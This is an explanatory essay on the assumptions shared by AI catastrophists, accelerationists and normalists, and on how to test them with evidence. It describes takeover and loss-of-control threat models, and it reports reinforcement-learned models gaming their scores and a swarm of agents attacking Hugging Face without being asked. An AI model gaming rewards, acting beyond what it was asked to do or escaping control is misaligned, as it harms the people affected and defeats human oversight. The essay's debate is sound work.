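# Assumptions shared by AI catastrophists and accelerationists, and how to test them

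## The two camps and the terms of their dispute

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the world soon fall roughly into two camps. Catastrophists think that advanced AI, on its present course, is likely to kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Accelerationists think that companies should build advanced AI as fast as possible because the gains outweigh the risks. The camps want opposite policies, but both often assume that AI has a general ability that grows as companies spend more on computing, and that this ability will soon speed up its own development and transform the world within years. Normalists reject much of this and expect AI to spread and affect the world as earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, did.

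### How companies build current models

Most of the systems in dispute are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, including computer code. Such a model contains billions of numbers, called parameters, which determine its output for a given input. Developers begin setting the parameters through pretraining, in which the model predicts the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it, over a vast collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. The model learns rules of grammar and facts of chemistry, to the extent that it does, because they help it predict text, without anyone programming them in.

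In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. At first, the scores came largely from people comparing answers, a technique that *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al.) credits with making conversational systems like ChatGPT possible. Developers later used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and do better at coding, mathematics and science. Because the score only approximates what the developer wants, the model may also learn to score well in ways the developer never intended.

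A developer turns a model into an agent by giving it a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and running it in a loop in which it chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the near future, described the coding agents of 2025 as something like employees because they would take instructions over a chat program and make substantial changes to code on their own, though unreliably.

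Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power and data, either in training or when the model is in use. According to *AI 2027*, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, some 67 times as many. The fictional company in the scenario then trains a model with 4 × 10^27 operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4. Scaling in use can mean letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Researchers check whether scaling has improved a model by using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the results. For example, a benchmark might contain several hundred programming problems, each with tests that a correct program passes.

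Both camps care less about current models than about what may follow them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Usage varies a good deal. Amadori and colleagues found that some experts set the bar for superintelligence at the brightest individual minds, while others set it much higher, at the combined intelligence of humanity.

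### The catastrophists

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare).

The argument starts from the premise that no known law of physics keeps silicon minds inferior to biological ones, and notes that airplanes and nuclear weapons also looked out of reach until people built them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted" because engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the parameters but do not individually choose the dispositions it produces. A company could therefore build a superintelligence before anyone solves the alignment problem, which is how to make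 it pursue the goals its operators intend. Amadori and colleagues lay out the steps that usually follow in the argument. A superintelligence would be good enough at planning to defeat attempts to control it. Most goals it might have would require energy, computing hardware and other resources, and at some point it would take those that people need to live, even if it hated no one. Its makers would not get a second try, since they could no longer switch it off or change its goals.

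The argument depends heavily on that last step. Engineers usually make complicated things safe by letting early versions fail and then fixing them. Someone who expects AI's failures to stay small enough to fix can accept most of the other steps without expecting extinction.

*AI 2027*, written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, predicted that superhuman AI would have an impact over the next decade "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution". It has two endings, a race and a more hopeful slowdown, which it describes as following from roughly the same premises. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by members of the same team at the AI Futures Project, summed up the earlier forecast as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The second possibility makes their case harder to dismiss, because it could happen even if alignment succeeds. If a company gets its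 superintelligences to obey, one person or a handful may control the world's only such systems for some months, and some of their options would amount to taking over the world. The team wants an international deal soon, under which AI research would be public and companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly. In their illustrative scenario, the United States and China reach such a deal in 2029 and humanity puts off superintelligence until 2040, though the team chose these dates because a concrete story needs a timeline. Events have since made the team more anxious. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and they called for a pause or a substantial slowing.

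Catastrophists differ in their confidence as well as their reasons. Amadori and colleagues reproduce estimates of the chance of human extinction ranging from 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks) to more than 95% (Yudkowsky). Critics tell Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) that their work will destroy the world, but the three complained that they had no standard argument to answer. They settled on Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to one.

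### The accelerationists

The movement that gave this camp its name began on Twitter in May 2022, when a user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from thermodynamics that matter tends toward arrangements that capture more free energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successive forms of this tendency. People should, in their view, help it along, following the "will of the universe". They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and they expect minds to move into other materials to reach the stars.

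A reader replied to the post with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The objection is sound, because nature tending toward something is no reason to want it. But the *Notes* also contain an argument that doesn't depend on physics. An economy is too complex for a regulator to model, so a regulator who steers a new technology will rely on crude predictions and suppress the variety of attempts through which people find out what the technology is good for. Competing firms try many things at once and keep what works. This is a serious argument for most inventions, but it is weaker for one whose first bad failure might leave no chance to try again, as the catastrophists say of superintelligence.

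In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the camp's best-known text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. His strongest argument is that if AI would cure a disease, each year of delay means the deaths of the people the disease kills that year. He wrote that medicine is "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together (Axios, *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). He concluded that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (404 Media) and called such preventable deaths a form of murder. How much weight the argument deserves depends on how much AI would in fact cure, and how soon. Andreessen expects "an intelligence takeoff that will expand our capabilities to unimagined heights" (Fortune, 2023), and estimated that AGI could raise American economic growth from about 2% a year to 100% (a separate Fortune article, 2023).

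Some company leaders have the same goal without adopting the slogans. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has said that the company is setting its sights on "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" and a "glorious future", as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted. Meta and Alibaba have announced similar ambitions.

### The normalists

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the third position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object that both utopians and dystopians treat it as something "akin to a separate species". They use "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

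Readers often took "normal" to mean unimportant. Narayanan and Kapoor answered them in September 2025 in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect profound effects, some of them impossible to foresee, but they hold that benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use, which takes time and leaves many chances to intervene. They also argue that people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that this does not look especially hard. They question the other camps' vocabulary. They consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and AGI so imprecise that people might not be able to tell, even afterwards, whether anyone had built it. They also warn against looking for a midpoint between their view and *AI 2027*. They write that each is a connected account of how technology affects society, so if theirs is wrong,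 it is probably entirely wrong.

Other critics of both camps care more about the present. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, a columnist in the British magazine Prospect called for more attention to the biased systems that already help to decide criminal cases and welfare claims. People can hold this view whatever they expect of superintelligence.

### Builders who warn

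The labels fit texts better than they fit people. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies kept building AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help create the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary.

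Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is especially hard to place. In a January 2026 essay he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", yet he criticized "doomerism", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

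His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and limits on speed for companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He says that pacing does not mean halting. Anthropic has committed only to the evaluators, who would make a slowdown easier to verify but would not themselves cause one. In the same essay, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, and he recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He therefore shares Andreessen's concern about the harm of delay, even though he asks for some delay.

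Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, publicly agreed with Amodei. Two days later President Trump, on the phone to a conference in Los Angeles, called the fear of AI taking over a hoax, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, promised him from the stage that no slowdown would happen. Huxiu's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title calls the affair a doomsday play for five men, attributed all of it to self-interest: Anthropic was about to sell shares, OpenAI was losing money, xAI was behind and Nvidia depends on the building boom. Such motives are a reason to check what these men say, but they do not settle whether the danger is real. Rivalry between states complicates the dispute further, since Amodei also asked Washington in his essay to keep powerful chips from China, and Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls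 Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

Amodei is not strictly an accelerationist, because he does not want AI developed as fast as possible. He is not quite a catastrophist either. Amadori and colleagues list his estimate of the risk at 10 to 25%, including deliberate misuse, and "likely" ordinarily means more than that.

### What a shared premise is

Suppose a council plans a new road through a village. The baker wants the road because passing drivers will buy bread, and her neighbor opposes it because the traffic will keep him awake. Both assume that drivers will come. If a traffic survey then finds that the road would stay almost empty, both lose their reasons, even though the survey did not examine whether drivers would buy bread or keep anyone awake.

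A shared premise is a claim about AI that both camps' arguments rely on, whether or not they state it. One can look for such claims, and see how much each argument depends on them, by supposing each claim false and asking what remains of each argument. For example, if AI will not soon become vastly more capable than people, Yudkowsky and Soares's warning does not apply to the near future. Andreessen can no longer promise "unimagined heights", but part of his argument survives, because slower, more ordinary progress in medical AI would still save lives.

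A shared value differs from a shared premise because no measurement of a model's abilities can refute it. The Prospect column traced both AI camps to a family of related philosophies and observed that each sincerely believes its actions could affect countless future humans. Concern for those people is a shared value. The camps can also share premises without sharing values. Jezos and bayeslord would welcome a future of non-biological minds that many catastrophists would count as the disaster they fear.

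People can also share a premise without agreeing on a date. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that, when they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and their median estimates were somewhat later. If 2027 passes without AGI, that forecast will have missed, but the claim that AI can automate its own research may still be true. The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, and it doesn't specify a year.

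People can also reach the same conclusion from different premises. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues for pacing because slower AI development would be smoother and therefore faster, while the AI Futures Project wants a slowdown to keep humanity alive. Their agreement on policy is not evidence that they share beliefs about the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premises of *AI 2027* but consider common ground on policy more important than shared beliefs. In 2025 they were drafting a joint statement with the *AI 2027* authors on the points where they agree.

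## Which premises the camps share, and who rejects them

Few people in either camp write out their whole argument. If one reconstructs a typical argument from each side, both run to seven steps, and the first six are the same:

1. Intelligence is one general ability. Skill at physics, programming and persuasion comes mostly from a single capacity, so a system with more of it does better at nearly every cognitive task.
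2. Scaling keeps raising that ability. Developers can go on improving AI with more computing power and data, using methods much like today's, until it passes the best humans.
3. The gains are fast. AI will pass people within years rather than decades.
4. AI speeds up its own development. Once AI does most of the research that produces better AI, each generation helps to build the next, and progress accelerates.
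5. Capable systems become general agents. An AI that is good enough at hard problems will also pursue outcomes over many steps, in all kinds of settings.
6. Capability soon becomes power. Within a few years, such AI will transform medicine, industry and war, and whoever directs it (perhaps the AI itself) will be able to reshape the world.

Catastrophists add that developers will be able to build such agents before they know how to control them, and conclude that governments should stop the work. Accelerationists add that people will stay in control, and conclude that every year of delay leads to more deaths.

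Catastrophists have worked out their version in more detail, especially the claim about agents. MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky and Soares lead, argues that working through a long problem is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* similarly claims that an AI capable of science and engineering will, by default, choose outputs that competently steer the world toward particular states. An accelerationist can accept that AI will steer the world, provided that people choose which states it steers toward.

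The catastrophists' argument depends less on superintelligence arriving soon than the accelerationists' argument does. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about AI, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. His concern would still apply if superintelligence took fifty years, but an accelerationist's promise of a cure would then do little for someone who has cancer now.

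### Where the arguments part

Amadori and colleagues sorted experts' published statements into three doctrines. Holders of the dominance doctrine expect whoever first builds a superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Holders of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of the superintelligence and probably die out. Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many tasks people do now but leave states and economies recognizable.

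The study found that proponents of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will develop and how far it will go. Both groups expect AI to take over AI research and progress to accelerate sharply. They also agree that nobody could contain a superintelligence that had already escaped control. They disagree about whether developers will find a reliable way to control one in time, which is a much narrower dispute than the slogans suggest. Neither side says anyone has solved this engineering problem.

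The study is based on a reading of texts and doesn't count how many experts hold each view. Its four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. Its categories only partly match the two camps. Someone who expects the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world may want to race, or may want a treaty so that nobody wins. The study cites Andreessen, the best-known accelerationist, mainly under the replacement doctrine, where it also places essays by Altman and Amodei. It is therefore better evidence that catastrophists share premises with people who want to win a race to superintelligence than with everyone who wants AI built quickly.

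The camps also disagree about whether it would be bad for machines to replace humans. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a "great success condition for a biological bootloader" (Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then hands over to it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took Musk to mean that he was ready to replace humans with machines. The post is too short to prove that, but the founders of e/acc would welcome such a future, so they could agree with the catastrophists that people will lose control.

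Others disagree about how to weigh the lives at stake. In the comments on Katja Grace's forum post *Winning the power to lose* (2025), the accelerationist Matthew Barnett wrote that his disputes with opponents often come down to values as well as facts. His example was how bad it would be if a slowdown delayed medicine that would have saved people's aging parents. Another commenter, Logan Riggs, reasoned that because about 1% of people die each year, delaying AI by a year is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by at least one percentage point. A third objected that this leaves out everyone not yet born, and Riggs agreed that counting them would justify a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. The calculation works only if advanced AI would nearly end death, which is an extreme version of the premise that capability soon becomes power. Riggs leaned toward caution and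 Barnett toward speed, but they could disagree without questioning that premise.

### The question before utopia or doom

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) ask whether AGI will transform society at all, a question they call "analytically prior" to whether it would help or harm people. They class both hopeful and fearful writers as "transformationalists". The group includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to merging with machines, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to fear them. The opposing group, the skeptics, doubts that AI can or will live up to such expectations.

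Fisher and Severini subdivide each group by how certain its members claim to be. Strong transformationalists consider the transformation inevitable, while weak ones consider it probable. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts, but they predict slower change. Theodore Modis, for example, expects growth to follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected use to settle at about 72%, but it later passed 90% in the United States. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

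They trace the transformationalist argument to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1993 Vinge gave three reasons to expect machines to surpass humanity: technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines will design better ones, and people will compete to have them first. The first two became standard in both camps. Both also accept the third, but catastrophists want to stop the competition, while many accelerationists want to win it.

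Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute rests on beliefs about history and technological change that science cannot prove or disprove. This seems right about forecasts for the next century, but too strong for the near-term claims. For example, people can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, and some have begun to.

The philosopher Dan Williams described the shared picture more recently. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, published in November, attributes a "superintelligence perspective" to many people who work on AI or its safety. It consists of three claims:

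- Within a few years AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically.
- This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
- Superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, instead of taking decades as electricity did.

These correspond to the steps about self-improvement, speed and power. Williams's list leaves out generality, scaling and agency, perhaps because people who hold the perspective rarely see a need to defend them.

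His main contribution is to separate the direction AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. He counts himself among the "responsible" skeptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly but doubt that it will transform everything within years. He thinks the strongest skeptical arguments challenge only speed and scale. That describes many normalists well, but it doesn't quite fit Narayanan, whom he lists as an example. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of superintelligence, so they also disagree about direction.

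People can also accept all the shared premises and join neither camp. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI will bring longer, healthier lives and enough wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. It also warns of AI takeover, takeover by the people who control superintelligence, and new weapons. It is mostly about how to prepare for all of these at once.

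### Accelerationists who reject the premises

The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2024) argued in *What the AI debate is really about* that the usual contrast between doomers and optimists is misleading. Most people who reject the warnings, he wrote, "are superintelligence skeptics". He called them normalizers because they argue about AI the way they argue about cryptocurrency or social media. Some worry about bias and others hope to get rich from startups, but few of them expect AI to become smarter than they are. If he is right, the apparent agreement between the camps comes from a few accelerationists whose views are unusual on their own side. However, he based his claim on months of reading and conversation, and offered no count.

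Accelerationists such as Andreessen are hard to classify. In a June 2023 essay he wrote that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" and will no more come alive than a toaster will, Fortune (2023) reported. He thus denies that capable systems become agents. This gives him a reason for calm that doesn't depend on solving alignment, since a machine with no aims of its own cannot turn against anyone. In the same essay he forecast something close to a normalist's future, in which AI raises productivity, prices fall and new industries hire displaced workers (Fortune). Four months later, in his manifesto, he promised an intelligence takeoff. The two texts are consistent if he expects immensely capable tools that never act for themselves.

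But his toaster comparison does not rebut the catastrophists' argument. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* requires only that AI behave as though it had goals, which it could do without being alive. Developers now sell agents that carry out long tasks.

Other accelerationists reject the claim about speed. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. Afterward Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the doomers' narratives had been wrong. Obsolete quotes both men in its introduction to interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most of the 20 said that their forecasts had moved slightly later over the previous year, but they remained as worried as before.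 One disappointing product could not settle when AGI would arrive. Williams noted that by November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Still, Krishnan and Sacks wanted American companies to build AI quickly even though they did not think AGI was near, so accelerationism does not require that premise.

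The best systematic evidence that the camps don't fully agree comes from *Why They Disagree* (2026), in which Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to extract arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman interview podcast up to March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The software then paired opposing arguments and traced each disagreement to its starting points. About 40% of these starting points were claims about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, 19% were claims about present facts and 11% were value judgments.

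Many of these disputes started from forecasts of progress, which suggests that optimists and pessimists differed over more than control. One of the optimists' main arguments, made by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Six more of their arguments were that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed by people rather than evolved. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans. However, the guests on one podcast do not represent a movement, and someone who thinks extinction is unlikely is not necessarily an accelerationist. The study therefore supports Yglesias's claim more for optimists in general than for people who want AI built as fast as possible.

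Catastrophists share the most premises with people who are trying to build superintelligence or want their country to build it first. They share far fewer with investors and officials whose main aim is to prevent regulation.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Many AI researchers reject the premise that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of nearly 500 researchers considered this outcome unlikely or very unlikely, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. These researchers may still expect AGI soon by some other method, and they answered before the advances of 2026.

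The idea that AI will speed up its own development has wider support, at least among AI researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

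Most interviewees accepted the feedback loop, but 16 of the 25 interviews contained doubts that it would lead to explosive growth. Many interviewees pointed to limits on computing power, and some to a shortage of good data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas for it, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Company researchers tended to see a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. One participant said that people who raise such scenarios in a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

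The sample is small and probably tilted toward people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed, about one in seven. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Fisher and Severini raised a similar objection to older surveys that Bostrom had relied on, because people who answer a questionnaire about when AGI will arrive are likely to think the question is sensible.

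A larger panel forecasts slower progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely with one another. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's answers to new questions between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median of 2047.

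These dates are conditional on AGI arriving, and they depend on a demanding definition of it. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050 overall. To count as AGI, a system on sale had to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The *AI 2027* team tracks a narrower milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Someone could expect this milestone soon and still doubt that AI will soon surpass the best lawyers and administrators. The two milestones would arrive close together only if intelligence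 is one general ability, or if AI coders quickly invent whatever abilities AI still lacks.

The panel's forecasts of AI's impact fully support neither the normalists nor their opponents. The institute asked where AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of historical importance. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, which is the comparison normalists make. They gave another 35% chance that it would reach one of the two higher levels, which include agriculture and the rise of humans.

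Forecasters have lately been too cautious about what AI can do. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize and include the Riemann hypothesis. Williams recalls that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. This is a good reason to doubt their dates for new capabilities, but a weaker reason to doubt their economic forecasts, because AI's economic effects depend on its use in places like hospitals, courts and building sites, while proving a theorem does not.

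### Whether the camps think advanced AI is inevitable

Critics often accuse both camps of assuming that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does. James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, calls this the "manufacture of inevitability". He argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that people repeat a prediction until investors and researchers act on it, other kinds of AI research lose support, and the prediction becomes more likely to come true. Fisher and Severini similarly write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

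Some accelerationists do say that advanced AI is inevitable. Fisher and Severini quote a 2021 essay in which Altman called the coming future "unstoppable". But catastrophists who call for a ban do not seem to share this premise. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% if governments do not respond aggressively soon, and they ask governments to halt development, which would be pointless if they thought a halt impossible. Some who want a pause may still expect superintelligence eventually. A commenter on Katja Grace's post supposed that even the most pessimistic do. But expecting it after a pause of several decades is different from expecting a race to build it this decade.

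The camps do share a conditional version of the claim, that companies will probably build superintelligence unless governments stop them. Unlike the six premises, this claim is partly about what people will choose to do, and believing it affects that choice. A company that expects its rivals to build superintelligence has a reason to hurry, and if it hurries, its rivals have the same reason to hurry.

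### Whose interests the shared picture serves

O'Sullivan also argues that the story of superintelligence is a strategy for power. He observes that the people who warn most loudly are building the technology, and that their warnings make them seem indispensable while drawing attention away from surveillance of workers and other present harms. Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) gives a recent example. When Musk's company SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, a major part of its pitch to investors depended on the claim that the industry is about to create AGI or superintelligence. Maréchal objects that people in mainstream debate treat AI's unmatched power to transform the world as settled fact.

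The AI Now Institute adds that catastrophists help sell AI by describing it as all-powerful, which makes it look worth investing in and encourages governments to treat it as a weapon that China must not have. The institute also cites the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars of public money pursuing broad advances in AI and failed.

As in the quarrel over Amodei's plan, a motive does not make a claim false. A drug company gains when people believe its drug works, and sometimes the drug does work, so regulators ask for trials. Williams makes a related point by contrasting AI companies with the company run by Elizabeth Holmes, who was convicted of fraud over a blood-testing machine that did not work. AI companies have built a technology that verifiably works in many fields, and many well-informed people outside those companies also take the superintelligence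 perspective seriously. The institute's complaint about catastrophists concerns the effects of what they say, which could be bad even if every warning were sincere and correct.

Interests matter most when someone's word is the only evidence. If a chief executive who owns shares in his company predicts superintelligence within two years and there is no other evidence for it, the prediction deserves little weight. If he cites a measurement that outsiders can repeat, his motive hardly matters. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed described pressures in both directions. Companies have investors to impress and attract people who already believe in superintelligence, while academics can lose standing by taking the idea seriously. Company researchers also see new models before anyone else, so their confidence may reflect better information as well as self-interest.

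Accelerationists make the same accusation against catastrophists. In Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen wrote that some who warn about AI are company leaders who would gain from rules that keep out new competitors. Earlier in the essay he asked a better question, "What is the testable hypothesis?", and complained that catastrophists mostly fail to say what would prove them wrong. The same question applies to the intelligence takeoff he announced four months later.

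## What counts as a test of a premise

Andreessen's request for a testable hypothesis has a standard answer in probability theory. An observation supports a premise only if the observation is more likely when the premise is true than when it is false. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the odds they gave the premise beforehand by the ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, to get the odds they should give it afterward.

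Suppose someone gives a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, to the premise that AI will soon speed up its own development. A new model then sets a record on a coding benchmark, which the person had thought 80% likely if the premise is true and 60% likely if it is false. The odds become 80 to 60, or 4 to 3, which is a probability of 57%. Suppose instead that outside auditors find that AI has let a laboratory finish its research in half the usual time. The person had thought this 80% likely if the premise is true but only 10% likely if it is false, so the odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

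| Chance of the observation if the premise is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the observation occurs | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

An observation that supporters and critics of a premise expect equally is not evidence for or against it, however impressive the observation is. Anyone who would count a success in favor of a premise must also count a failure against it, and the stronger the test, the more a failure counts against the premise.

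People who start far apart can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree. Someone who began at 5% should move only to about 30% after the auditors' finding. Weak evidence can also add up. Four independent observations, each with a ratio of 4 to 3, would together raise 50% to 76%, but four records set by the same model are closer to one observation. Nobody can look these probabilities up, so both sides have to write them down before they see the result.

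### A failed search for disagreements

In July 2025 Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Sayash Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Participants looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and to their surprise found none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

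The essay also helps explain the failure. Both sides expect AI to remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as top humans. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks gradually and people to move to other work. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically only once AI fully automates AI research. Most observations before that point are therefore about equally likely under either view. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade. That test is clear, but its result would come too late to help anyone prepare.

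Both sides also thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. That result alone would therefore do little to show which side is right.

A year later, that forecast is coming true. In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that models had started to saturate most major benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* similarly found that tests meant to stay hard for years were saturating in months. But the forecast was only that saturation was possible, so it could hardly have failed.

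Several other shared forecasts cannot be settled yet. The authors expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that people would still do most jobs in early 2029. None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

They also expected that in early 2029 AI would be unable to discover new science independently. This has held up worst of their forecasts. Williams reports that in 2026, even before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, AI produced a computer-checked proof that solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. If mathematics counts as science, the forecast has probably failed already. It looked better in AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents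 did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors, acting as reviewers, rejected the results. However, the test covered only two cases, and reviewers who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach.

A forecast that both sides share can still test them if they are not equally confident in it. Suppose the *AI 2027* side had given independent discovery by 2029 a 40% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor had given it 10%. Both would have predicted that it would not happen, but if it did, the likelihood ratio would favor the *AI 2027* side 4 to 1. The Asterisk essay says that the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029. It gives no probabilities for most of its shared forecasts, so nobody can do this calculation for them with real numbers.

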